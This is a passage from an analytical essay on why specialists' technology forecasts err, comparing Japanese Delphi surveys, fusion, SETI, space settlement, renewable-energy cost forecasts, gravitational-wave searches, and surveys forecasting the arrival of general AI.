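Japan's surveys show how large such a difference can be. The government has run one about every five years since 1971, covering hundreds of technologies. For the sixth, NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) compared the dates from respondents who rated their expertise as high with the dates from all respondents. (NISTEP is Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy.) The specialists gave earlier average dates in all 14 fields, including these:

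| Field | Specialists' average date | Everyone's average date | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life science | 2013.8 | 2016.2 | 2.4 |
| Electronics | 2012.0 | 2014.1 | 2.1 |
| Space | 2011.6 | 2013.3 | 1.7 |
| Resources and energy | 2014.3 | 2015.7 | 1.4 |
| Information | 2008.7 | 2009.2 | 0.5 |
| All 1,027 topics compared | 2010.8 | 2012.3 | 1.5 |

Counting from 1996, all respondents expected an average wait of 16.3 years, while the specialists expected 14.8, which is 9% shorter. In the example of students choosing a technology, the trained insiders' wait was more than a quarter shorter than the trained outsiders'. The 1.5-year gap in the Japanese survey is also much smaller than the bias of decades that AI Impacts suspects among AI researchers.

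Very few specialists answered on any one topic. For each of the first ten topics in the materials section, between one and four people rated their expertise as high, often out of a hundred or more respondents. A comparison on a single topic therefore means little, though much of the noise should cancel out over a thousand topics. The other respondents did not represent science as a whole, because they had mostly chosen to work in the same broad field as the specialists. If materials scientists are all somewhat hopeful about new materials, comparing them with one another won't reveal that shared optimism.

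Seeing other people's answers doesn't necessarily close the gap. In the Japanese survey, the second round moved the average date 0.7 years later and narrowed the spread of dates by about a quarter. But *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001), an analysis of a 1998 German survey, found that people with more expertise were less willing to move towards the average. In most of the fields, people with less expertise were also more likely to drop out before the second round. Specialists therefore had more weight in the final average than in the first, so selection can also happen within a survey.

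Feedback may not even produce agreement. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, examined five national surveys and found that second-round judgements usually varied more than first-round ones. Their other main finding was that judgements of each topic's importance shifted systematically between the rounds.

### Whether the specialists' dates were worse

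An earlier forecast isn't necessarily less accurate. Suppose specialists expect a technology in 15 years and other scientists expect it in 16.5. The specialists are closer if it takes 14 years, but the other scientists are closer if it takes 25. Specialists may give earlier dates because they have seen unpublished results.

Tichy recommended mixing specialists with less specialised experts, but Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, argued that Japan's fifth survey would have been more reliable with only experts on the panels. They wrote about five years after that survey, when most of its forecasts had yet to come due, so they can't have measured reliability mainly by whether the forecasts came true.

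NISTEP has since gone back to see what did. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly by about 2009. This sounds impressive, but the scoring was generous. The assessors counted space tourism as partly realised by 2009, for instance. 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by a Japanese institute for futures research, separates full from partial success about twenty years after each survey:

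| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The choice of topics also inflated the first survey's score. According to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast*, the assessors scored 530 of the survey's 644 topics. They seem to have included topics due after 1991 only if these had already come true, which excluded later forecasts that might have failed.

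The assessors didn't measure how many years early or late the forecasts were, because it is often hard to say when a technology arrived. They also scored the panel as a whole, so the specialists' 1.5-year lead remains untested.

The results by field suggest that specialists' earlier dates could have made forecasts more accurate in some fields and less accurate in others. In the fifth survey, respondents expected 46 life science topics to come true after 2010, but the assessors judged that 29 of them had done so, at least partly, by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came true early. Specialists in the next survey gave their earliest dates relative to everyone else in life science, where they may have been right to be more hopeful. In energy and space, giving earlier dates would probably have made their forecasts worse.

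Two of the Japanese forecasts are about goals in fields that have missed predicted dates. In the fifth survey, the panel expected a permanently staffed observation base on the Moon in 2015, and there still isn't one. In the sixth, the panel expected fusion reactors to be developed in "2026 or later", the last category on the form. That forecast has held up so far, but the category has no end date, so only development before 2026 could have proved it wrong.

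The panels that examined the failures mostly blamed technical problems. In energy and space, cost was another major reason. In the fourth and fifth surveys, about 30% of the failures occurred because a different invention had made the expected one unnecessary. Alexey Sukharev, who worked on a 2026 study of Japan's transport forecasts, made a similar point to HSE University in Moscow. He suggested that experts may often get medium-term forecasts wrong because they can't tell which of several similar technologies, such as battery and hydrogen cars, will succeed commercially.

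### Ordinary technologies also slip

The Japanese surveys make it possible to check whether a high slip rate is peculiar to fields with a grand goal. The sixth survey repeated 51 materials topics from the fifth, such as ceramic parts, solar cells and superconductors. Over the five years between the surveys, the expected date moved later for 49 of them, stayed the same for one and moved earlier for one. The average change across the dates that NISTEP lists is 5.8 years, which gives a slip rate of

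5.8 / 5 ≈ 1.2.

If anything, the dates should have moved earlier, because the fifth survey asked when something would happen in Japan and the sixth asked when it would happen anywhere in the world. But the rate may be inflated, because topics that had already succeeded would have dropped out of the comparison, and because Japan's economy slumped between the surveys, which may have made all respondents more pessimistic.

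The record for medicine is longer. In 1977 the panel expected that by 1993 there would be practical ways to stop cancer from spreading through the body. In 1992 two panels gave 2007 and 2011, a slip rate of 0.9 or 1.2 years per year. The rate for official American fusion plans between 1976 and 2021 was 0.93. Many researchers presumably hope to cure cancer, but the topics in materials science included stronger ceramics and purer steel, which few people take up as a cause. A forecast date that slips by about a year every year is therefore weak evidence that a field has attracted unusually hopeful people.

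Delphi surveys in other countries have produced optimistic forecasts too. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers followed up with contributors to a 1969 survey. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### What physicists expect

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, asked physicists about fusion, space colonies and aliens in a single poll and published the results in *Futuristic Physicists?* on his blog, Do the Math. He invited professors at several leading American physics departments, along with graduate students and undergraduates, to say when humans would probably achieve each of twenty things. The choices were within 50, 500 or 5,000 years, eventually, probably never, and almost certainly never.

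| Achievement | Median professor's answer | Professors who thought it unlikely ever to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread self-driving cars | within 50 years | 4% |
| Society powered by fusion | within 500 years | 8% |
| Permanent colony on the Moon | within 5,000 years | 18% |
| Permanent colony on Mars | eventually | 22% |
| Conversation with intelligent aliens | eventually | 42% |

Self-driving cars were the only item that the median professor expected within 50 years. Most of these professors presumably didn't work on fusion or space colonies, so they were informed outsiders. They were much less hopeful than the fusion companies or Musk.

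But the poll can't measure the difference in years. Someone who expected fusion in 60 years and someone who expected it in 400 both had to choose "within 500 years". Murphy also specified fusion of deuterium alone, which is harder than fusing deuterium with tritium, and asked when it would power society rather than when the first plant would run.

Across the whole poll, people with more training in physics were more pessimistic, a pattern that Murphy calls the "expert gradient". Undergraduates largely dismissed three of the twenty ideas, graduate students seven and professors eleven. Tichy found the reverse, but the questions were different. Much of the gradient comes from ideas such as teleportation, warp drive and artificial gravity, where the known laws of physics are a serious obstacle that a physics degree helps people to recognize.

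Fusion and the colonies on the Moon and Mars were among the exceptions to the gradient. Undergraduates were a little more doubtful about the colonies than graduate students. Knowing more physics can change someone's mind about whether a warp drive is possible, but it helps much less in predicting when engineers will finish a reactor or who will pay for a Mars colony.

Murphy compared different people at different career stages, so even the poll's warp drive result doesn't prove that the professors learned to be pessimistic. The optimists may instead have left physics before becoming professors, and selection would then have made the field more pessimistic.

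### Separating selection, learning and personal stake

At least three things could explain why Tichy's specialists were more optimistic. Optimists may have chosen the topic, the specialists may have learned about real progress, or they may have had something to gain from optimistic forecasts. A survey that asks everybody once will produce the same gap in each case. People who rate their own expertise highly may also be confident about most things, including technology.

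Comparing groups of specialists can narrow down the causes of their optimism. Tichy's business experts and academics rated their own expertise equally highly, but the business experts were more optimistic. Money or involvement in a project could explain that difference, but hopeful people entering the field would not explain it by itself. However, companies may also attract the more hopeful specialists, or their experts may know more than academics about products that are nearly ready.

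Tichy found that the experts' extra optimism was greatest for the least pioneering innovations and for changes in how organisations work. He attributes the bias to the experts' involvement and to their underestimating the problems of putting an innovation into practice and getting people to adopt it. For these ordinary technologies, his explanation fits better than selection, because people drawn to a field by a grand goal should be most over-hopeful about its boldest ideas. It is less clear that his explanation applies to molecular assemblers or Mars colonies, where few of the advocates have ever had a product to introduce.

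The size of the gap between specialists and other scientists is informative, but it doesn't set a strict limit on selection. If training made specialists more cautious, it could hide a larger difference that existed when they joined. Separating selection from the effects of training requires surveying the same people before and after they enter a field, as Dawson and colleagues did for the self-employed. Vickers and colleagues plan to repeat their survey on the existence of extraterrestrial life every five years, but it doesn't track individuals. If astrobiologists as a group become more doubtful, the surveys won't show whether believers changed their minds or doubters joined the field.

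## What the four fields share, and fields where specialists expected too little

Nobody seems to have measured how hopeful people were when they entered fusion, nanotechnology, SETI or space settlement. Comparing the fields is a rougher way to look for the causes of specialists' forecasting errors, but some explanations fit one field much better than another.

### How the four fields differ

| | Fusion power | Molecular assembler | SETI | Space settlement |
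|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people join because they believe in the goal? | probably many, though the physics also attracts people | most advocates | most searchers believe aliens exist, but not all expect a signal soon | most advocates |
| How soon do results test a forecast? | years to decades, as each machine runs | almost no tests for decades | silence settles very little | months for boosters, years for Mars landings, generations for a city |
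| Does partial success pay? | rarely, before a plant sells electricity | not for assemblers, though other nanotechnology sells | no | yes for launches and satellites, no for settlements |
| Does the work depend on one funder? | mostly on governments until recently | it had hardly any funder | on NASA until 1993, then on a few donors | on NASA at first, now largely on SpaceX |
| Does nature prove the goal possible? | stars prove fusion, not power plants | cells prove molecular machines, not dry factories | Earth is the only example | no |
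| Is success well defined? | yes, for electricity sent to a grid | no, "assembler" means several devices | yes, but failure isn't | yes for a landing, less so for a self-sustaining city |

Belief in the goal draws people to all four fields, so it can't explain why their records differ. The other rows of the table vary a good deal from field to field.

Of the four fields, fusion has the best measures of progress. At Livermore, for example, fusion experiments released less than 1% of the laser's energy in 2012 and more than four times the laser's energy in 2025. Newcomers can check their hopes against such numbers, which leaves less room for selection bias. The evidence is fairly strong that the tokamak planners underestimated the difficulty and cost, and that a lack of funding then lengthened the delay. Selection bias probably contributed only a little to these errors, since the outside panel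 of 1978 shared much of the insiders' confidence. The most likely cause of the laser's delay, which funding doesn't explain, is that physicists relied on simulations they hadn't tested at full energy.

SETI may have nothing to find, however much astronomers improve the search. It is too early to call Shostak's forecasts wrong, because the first of his bets is still open. But they were probably overconfident, since his range for the number of civilisations excluded zero. Selection could easily have caused this, as the range came from people who had chosen to search, and the evidence that it did is moderate. The evidence that selection also caused the slip in his dates is much weaker, because the missing telescope dishes could explain the slip on their own.

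Public money for nanotechnology went to projects other than the assembler, and the chemists who could have tested Drexler's reactions mostly ignored them, so for two decades there were hardly any results that could have corrected the forecasts. The case for selection bias is stronger here than in the other fields because the advocates and the chemists disagreed so sharply. But it is still only suggestive, given the advocates' lack of laboratory experience and the results of the Wired poll.

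Companies and governments buy launches, but nobody has offered to pay for a town in orbit or on Mars, so cheaper rockets remove only one of the obstacles to space settlement. There is strong evidence that O'Neill's budget was too low partly because he trusted Shuttle figures from NASA, which was trying to win funds. The planning fallacy is the best explanation for Musk's overoptimistic dates. The evidence for it is moderate: he was forecasting his own project, and the delays continued when money was plentiful. Enthusiasm clearly drew people into the L5 Society, but that doesn't show that it determined anyone's forecasts.

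### Four fields known for their failures

These four fields are a poor sample of specialist forecasts because they come to mind easily as examples of premature ones. Fusion's forecasts are even the subject of a joke. Suppose specialists are too hopeful in half of all fields and too cautious in the other half. Four fields picked at random would all turn out too hopeful only one time in 16, so that result would be decent evidence that specialists tend to be too hopeful. But if someone picks four fields because they are famous for missed dates, all four will be too hopeful whether the true share is 50% or 95%, so the result can't be used to estimate the share.

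Fields also drop off such lists when they succeed. Detecting gravitational waves was once about as speculative as anything in the table, but *10 Years of GW Astronomy* reports that detectors now register several events a week. On the other hand, many hopeful projects collapsed so early that nobody remembers their predicted dates, and including them would make specialists look worse.

Japan's Delphi surveys are a fairer sample because the organisers chose hundreds of topics before anyone knew how they would turn out. Nearly all the dates for the repeated materials topics slipped too. But the organisers mainly asked when something would happen, and specialists have been most clearly too cautious in forecasting how much something that already exists will cost.

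### Wind, solar and battery costs

In 2015 Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 wind specialists what electricity from a typical new project would cost in future years (*Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*). An expert elicitation is a structured survey in which specialists give probabilities as well as best guesses. Each specialist gave a middle estimate, a low one with a 10% chance that the true cost would be lower, and a high one with a 10% chance that it would be higher. The costs covered building, financing and running the turbines, spread over all the electricity they would produce.

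In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) compared specialists' earlier forecasts with actual costs. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 28–36% on land and 28–49% at sea. In both cases, they fell below even the typical specialist's low-cost estimate.

Turbines grew faster than expected as well. The specialists had forecast typical sizes for 2030, and by 2019, after five of the 16 years, turbines had already grown by 44–48% of the predicted amount. At that pace they would reach the 2030 sizes in about

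2014 + 5 / 0.46 ≈ 2025.

The implied date moved about five years earlier in five years, a slip rate of −1.

Loans and steel had become unexpectedly cheap. The specialists had been told to ignore such changes when answering the survey, but allowing for them closes only a small part of the gap. Wiser and colleagues also point to auctions, which made developers compete on price, and to the rapid growth of manufacturing for offshore wind. When they surveyed 140 specialists in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones.

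Among wind power specialists in 2015, the more optimistic made more accurate forecasts. For offshore wind, the people whom the organisers had singled out as leading experts were also more accurate. For onshore wind, the specialists as a group had also been more optimistic than most published forecasts of the time. Wind power may therefore have selected for optimists too, but if it did, their optimism improved the forecasts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct specialists' forecasts by a fixed amount, because a correction toward the outsiders' view would have made these forecasts worse.

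Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, ran a broader test. They took six energy technologies for which they had both old expert forecasts and actual costs in 2019, and compared the experts with simple models that used only the data available when each forecast began. Some of the models assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

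cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ.

With a learning rate of 28%, for instance, four doublings cut the cost to 0.72⁴, or about 27%, of its starting value. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer. But both the experts' and the models' forecasts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Wiser and colleagues mention that several earlier surveys about solar power had the same error.

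Forecasts for batteries look even more cautious. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. Their trend line puts battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. The forecasts vary widely, though, so the trend line isn't any one specialist's prediction.

The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar power has already had one. Predicting rapid progress may damage a specialist's reputation in an established industry, but a fusion company has more reason to fear predicting slow progress.

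Outsiders made the same error. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, most models of the energy economy overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how quickly they would spread. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data didn't reveal. If so, unforeseen changes helped solar and wind, whereas fusion was held back because it never received the budgets its planners requested.

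These cost forecasts have been tested over only a fairly short period. The wind survey's forecasts extend to 2050, so five years of falling costs can't show whether its long-range estimates were too cautious.

### Gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that spread out from moving masses, such as two black holes circling each other. Those who searched for them were right that they existed and could be detected, but at least one leading searcher expected success far too early.

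Joseph Weber began building gravitational-wave detectors at the University of Maryland around 1960. Bartusiak (2000) reports in *Bars and Measures* that his fellow physicists expected detection to take a century of experiments. It took a little over half that. Kip Thorne, a theorist at the California Institute of Technology who became one of the search's main advocates, was too optimistic. He bet that physicists would detect the waves before 1988, according to Preposterous Universe's *Gravitational Waves at Last* (2016). The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which Thorne had helped to found, made the first detection on 14 September 2015, more than 27 years after his deadline.

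Sceptics stayed out of this field, as the selection model predicts. Bartusiak (2000) explains in *The Music of the Spheres* that most people who studied black holes didn't expect anyone to detect gravitational waves soon, so few of them examined the waves closely. Thorne did, because he "thought there was a shot at it" and because he disliked working on what others were already studying. He was therefore more hopeful than the people who stayed out, but believing there was a chance of detection is much weaker than expecting it.

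Thorne did not at first believe in the method that worked. LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms at right angles and compares them when they return, which shows whether one arm has stretched relative to the other. In *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, III* (Thorne, 2017), he recalls calling the idea "not promising" in a textbook, because it meant measuring movements a trillion times smaller than the wavelength of the light. He changed his mind over the next three years, partly through long discussions with Rainer Weiss, who had worked out how to deal with the main sources of noise, so at least some of his later confidence came from what he learned.

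Physicists predicted the signal much better than the date. At a workshop in 1978, they estimated that the strongest burst in a typical year would change lengths by about one part in 10²¹. The first signal LIGO detected was that strong. Over an arm four kilometres long, it amounts to

4,000 m × 10⁻²¹ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m,

about 400 times less than the width of a proton. Thorne admits that the match was partly luck.

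For its 1989 construction proposal, the LIGO team took its estimates of how often neutron stars collide from astrophysicists with no direct connection to the project. Their best estimate was that the nearest collision in a typical year would be about 320 million light years away. The first one LIGO observed, in 2017, was less than half as far away. Estimates for black hole collisions were so uncertain that the team included none. Thorne privately and correctly guessed that black holes would provide the strongest signals, because a pair ten times as heavy can be detected ten times as far away, and so within 1,000 times the volume.

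Using outside estimates is a sensible protection against selection bias, and SETI researchers could have asked biologists for estimates in a similar way. But this works only for numbers that outsiders can estimate. Only the builders knew enough about the detector to predict when it would reach the necessary sensitivity.

Some LIGO insiders were less confident than the project's public case suggested. The Tech (2025) quotes Thorne recalling Weiss's "extreme relief" at the discovery. Thorne thought Weiss had felt guilty about persuading hundreds of young people to join a field that had spent over a billion dollars without detecting anything. Outsiders had doubts too. The physicist Sean Carroll recalls on Preposterous Universe that after a talk when LIGO had just begun taking data, the audience muttered that it would never succeed.

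A few years before the discovery, Carroll predicted it would come within five years, and people criticized him because earlier forecasts had failed. But by then physicists knew how sensitive the upgraded detector should be and roughly what signals to expect. Missed dates are a good reason to ask what has changed since, but they aren't enough to reject a forecast that rests on much better evidence.

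Even a public bet may not be a sincere forecast. In 1995 Thorne bet a group of researchers that LIGO would detect a gravitational wave before they could simulate two black holes merging. He lost, but he said in Caltech Magazine's *The Universe Has Spoken* that he had been trying to goad them into working harder.

Believers in gravitational waves also had observational evidence for their elegant theory. In 1974 astronomers found a neutron star and a dense companion whose orbit was shrinking by a few metres a year, about what physicists would expect if the pair were losing energy as gravitational waves, according to Science News. Supersymmetry, a theory that predicts a partner for every known type of particle, had no comparable evidence. Nautilus' *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* describes physicists' 2000 bet on whether experiments would detect one of these partners within ten years.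 Sixteen years later, the Large Hadron Collider had found none, and the believers conceded. The particles may still exist at energies the collider can't reach, but supersymmetry's supporters had much less reason for confidence than Thorne did.

### Whether frequent sales keep forecasts accurate

Wind, solar and batteries differ most clearly from the four fields with missed dates in whether partial success pays, one of the six features in the first table. Manufacturers were already selling turbines, panels and battery packs when specialists made their forecasts, and each sale gave specialists a new price they could check those forecasts against. If such feedback improves forecasts, they should be more accurate for things people often make and sell than for things nobody has made.

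| Forecast | Already on sale? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power costs (2015) | yes | costs fell faster than forecast |
| Landing a reusable booster within a year (2014) | launches were, reusable boosters weren't | took about 1.2 times as long |
| Japanese materials topics (1992) | earlier versions of many were | dates slipped about 1.2 years per year |
| Ignition at Livermore (2009) | no | took 3.9 times as long |
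| Cost of a Shuttle flight (early 1970s) | no | about 16 times the forecast |
| Gravitational waves before 1988 | no | more than 27 years late |

The pattern mostly holds for the size of the errors. Even a specialist who had expected no change at all in the cost of wind power would have been too high in 2019 by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 2,

whereas NASA's figure for the Shuttle was wrong by a factor of 16. Musk's record fits too, since his booster forecast, which SpaceX could test on flights that customers had paid for, was far more accurate than his Mars dates.

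Frequent sales don't push the errors in one direction, though. Specialists who see a steady trend tend to extend it, so they are too cautious if progress speeds up and too hopeful if it slows down. Before 2014, each doubling of the world's wind capacity had cut the cost on land by 10–20%. Over the next five years, each doubling cut it by 35–46%, so extending the old trend would have been about as wrong as the specialists' forecasts were. At sea, costs rose from 2000 to 2014 even though developers kept building wind farms. The Japanese materials topics also fit the idea poorly, because companies already sold many related products and the dates still slipped.

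Part of the difference may be that predicting the price of a working machine is easier than predicting when someone will build the first one. This explanation is hard to separate from the effect of frequent sales, since a machine has to exist before anyone can sell it. The Princeton tokamak provides a small test, because it was already running but nobody was building and selling copies when government analysts wrongly expected machines like it to reach breakeven within about three years.

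Simple, standard designs could matter more than either. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* says that experts are poor at estimating future costs directly, especially for new technologies, but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. It describes a method that turns those judgements into cost forecasts. For solar panels, onshore wind and a type of solar plant that concentrates sunlight, the forecast ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. Solar panels are simple and nearly identical, while ITER and the Livermore laser are complicated and unique. But simple products are also the ones factories mass-produce, so this explanation overlaps with frequent sales as well.

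Space launch shows how limited the benefit can be. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law closely, and projects that they will fall from about $3,800 a kilogram now to $300 in 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. Anyone can check that forecast as the launches happen, but it gives no date for a city on Mars, which needs much more than cheap launches.

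A handful of cases can't settle which feature matters. Suppose that wind, solar and batteries count as three fields with cautious forecasts, alongside the four with hopeful ones. A feature that belonged to three of the seven fields at random would pick out exactly the cautious three one time in 35. After a search through six such features, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

1 − (34/35)⁶ ≈ 16%.

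That is already too high for comfort, and counting three separate fields is generous. Wind, solar and batteries benefited from many of the same policies and grew in the same years, so they are closer to one case than to three. With one cautious field and four hopeful ones, a random feature that belonged to a single field would fit one time in five, and the chance that at least one of six fits rises to

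1 − (4/5)⁶ ≈ 74%.

A better test would start, as Japan's surveys did, with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could then record how often people were making and selling each one when the specialists gave their forecasts, and check whether the errors were smaller for the technologies sold more often.

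## Which features AI research shares with these fields

AI research also seems to attract people who expect it to reach its goal soon. AI Impacts argued that this makes AI researchers' forecasts too early, probably by decades. It expected the bias to be stronger among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

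### The two-decade gap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, had collected public predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts sorted the forecasters into groups and estimated when each one thought AI would more likely than not have arrived. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median date |
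|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AI Impacts treated the 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on the difference due to selection bias. It reasoned that the planning fallacy and wishful thinking would also widen the gap, so selection probably caused only part of it.

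The main caveat is that AGI researchers may have expected AI sooner because they knew more. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, tried to distinguish the planning fallacy, selection and expertise by the shape of the forecasts. The planning fallacy might shorten every wait by the same fraction, while selection should make AGI researchers resemble the most hopeful of the other AI researchers. Expertise might show up as dates that nobody close to the work would predict, or as a narrower band of forecasts. All three would look much alike on a graph, and all roughly fitted the data.

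Comparing AGI researchers with other AI researchers does not put a firm upper limit on selection bias. The groups were small, and Grace notes that people who volunteer public predictions give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. If AI researchers in general were too hopeful, the comparison would miss the bias they shared with AGI researchers. However, AI Impacts mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers, so people who choose computer science may not be more inclined to expect early dates.

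### How the dates have moved since

Most newer surveys don't compare AGI researchers with their colleagues, but they can be used to calculate slip rates. The first three rows below are about the date by which AI researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. The last is the median forecast date for the first general AI system, taken from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events.

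| Forecasters | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same researchers, asked twice | 2062 (in 2016) | 2076 (in 2019) | 4.7 |
| Separate surveys | 2061 (in 2016) | 2060 (in 2022) | −0.2 |
| Separate surveys | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) | −13 |
| Metaculus | 2055 (January 2022) | 2033 (June 2025) | −6.4 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* gives the figures for researchers asked twice. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the Metaculus figures and the 2061 date, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 13-year jump.

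The predicted date for fusion receded by about a year every year, whereas AI's has come closer. Hopeful newcomers can't easily explain a slip rate of −13, because in the selection model they only make a field correct itself more slowly. Metaculus forecasters also revised their forecasts sharply, though they didn't have to join the field. The most likely cause is that everyone saw the same surprising progress. By 2025 the Metaculus median had reached 2033, the date that AGI researchers had given years earlier. This weakens the idea that only people who had chosen the field could believe in such a date, though it doesn't prove the researchers right.

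The best hint of selection in these data comes from the researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecast moved 14 years later, while researchers whom the surveyors first contacted in 2019 gave almost the same date as the 2016 group had. This pattern would appear if experience made researchers more doubtful and hopeful newcomers kept the field's average steady. But the newly contacted researchers weren't all newcomers to the field, and people who agree to answer twice may be unusual.

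These dates still depend heavily on judgement, which leaves plenty of room for bias. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable at 2116. A machine that did every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording. The date for full automation had also changed, from 2164 in the survey a year earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

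### Likenesses and unlikenesses

The six questions used to compare fusion, assemblers, SETI and space settlement give a mixed result for AI.

| Question | AI research | Most similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Do people join because they believe in the goal? | probably many at the leading companies, fewer across the whole field | the assembler |
| How soon do results test a forecast? | within months, for skills that a computer can score | reusable boosters |
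| Does partial success pay? | yes, very well | wind power |
| Does the work depend on one funder? | no, though a few companies dominate it | private fusion |
| Does nature prove the goal possible? | brains prove intelligence, not machine intelligence | the assembler |
| Is success well defined? | yes for tests, no for AGI | the assembler |

The most worrying similarity is that AI research also has a vague goal. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has forecast systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Economists might not consider the goal met until AI can do most paid work. These milestones could arrive years apart, so a forecaster can claim success by choosing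 the easiest or postpone failure by choosing the hardest, as someone could with the term "assembler" in nanotechnology.

Like the fusion companies Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, AI companies make forecasts while raising money. AI company leaders give earlier dates than most specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The leaders' need for investors could explain this gap, but so could their access to unreleased models.

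AI differs most from the four fields in its feedback. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizons of the best public models have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

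These figures are rough, but the errors matter less than one might think. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At METR's rate, models improve by that factor in

3.6 × log₂(2.3) ≈ 4.3 months.

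A tokamak programme that was wrong by a factor of 2.3 might need a new machine and another decade.

AI also has paying users. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Companies with that much revenue can keep working on AGI even if it takes longer than expected, and they learn every day which tasks their models fail at.

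AI tools also speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a heavily redacted METR study suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Drexler's assemblers were supposed to build more assemblers, and O'Neill's colonies were supposed to build more colonies. AI researchers already have this kind of help, while in both of those plans it would have begun only after somebody built the first assembler or colony.

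Most good measurements of AI concern tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to train models on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up since 2024 in several measures but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people share METR's results as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although the tasks come from software engineering.

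Mathematics is the strongest example of fast progress, and its results can be checked. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. No result in the four fields' records came so far ahead of what most specialists expected. But choosing a good research direction, unlike proving a theorem, has no definite standard of success.

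### People who expect AI and fear it

Many people enter AI safety because they think AI is dangerous. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. Someone who believes this has no obvious reason to want such AI to arrive early. Fusion researchers seem very unlikely to want work on reactors slowed or stopped, but more than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, wanted this for the most advanced AI systems.

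When people who forecast early AI also fear it, wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for their forecasts, but selection can still explain them. Someone who expects dangerous AI in five years has a more urgent reason to work on safety than someone who expects it in fifty, so safety research may select for early dates as strongly as a company does. "Optimism" in the selection model means expecting early success, whether or not one hopes for it.

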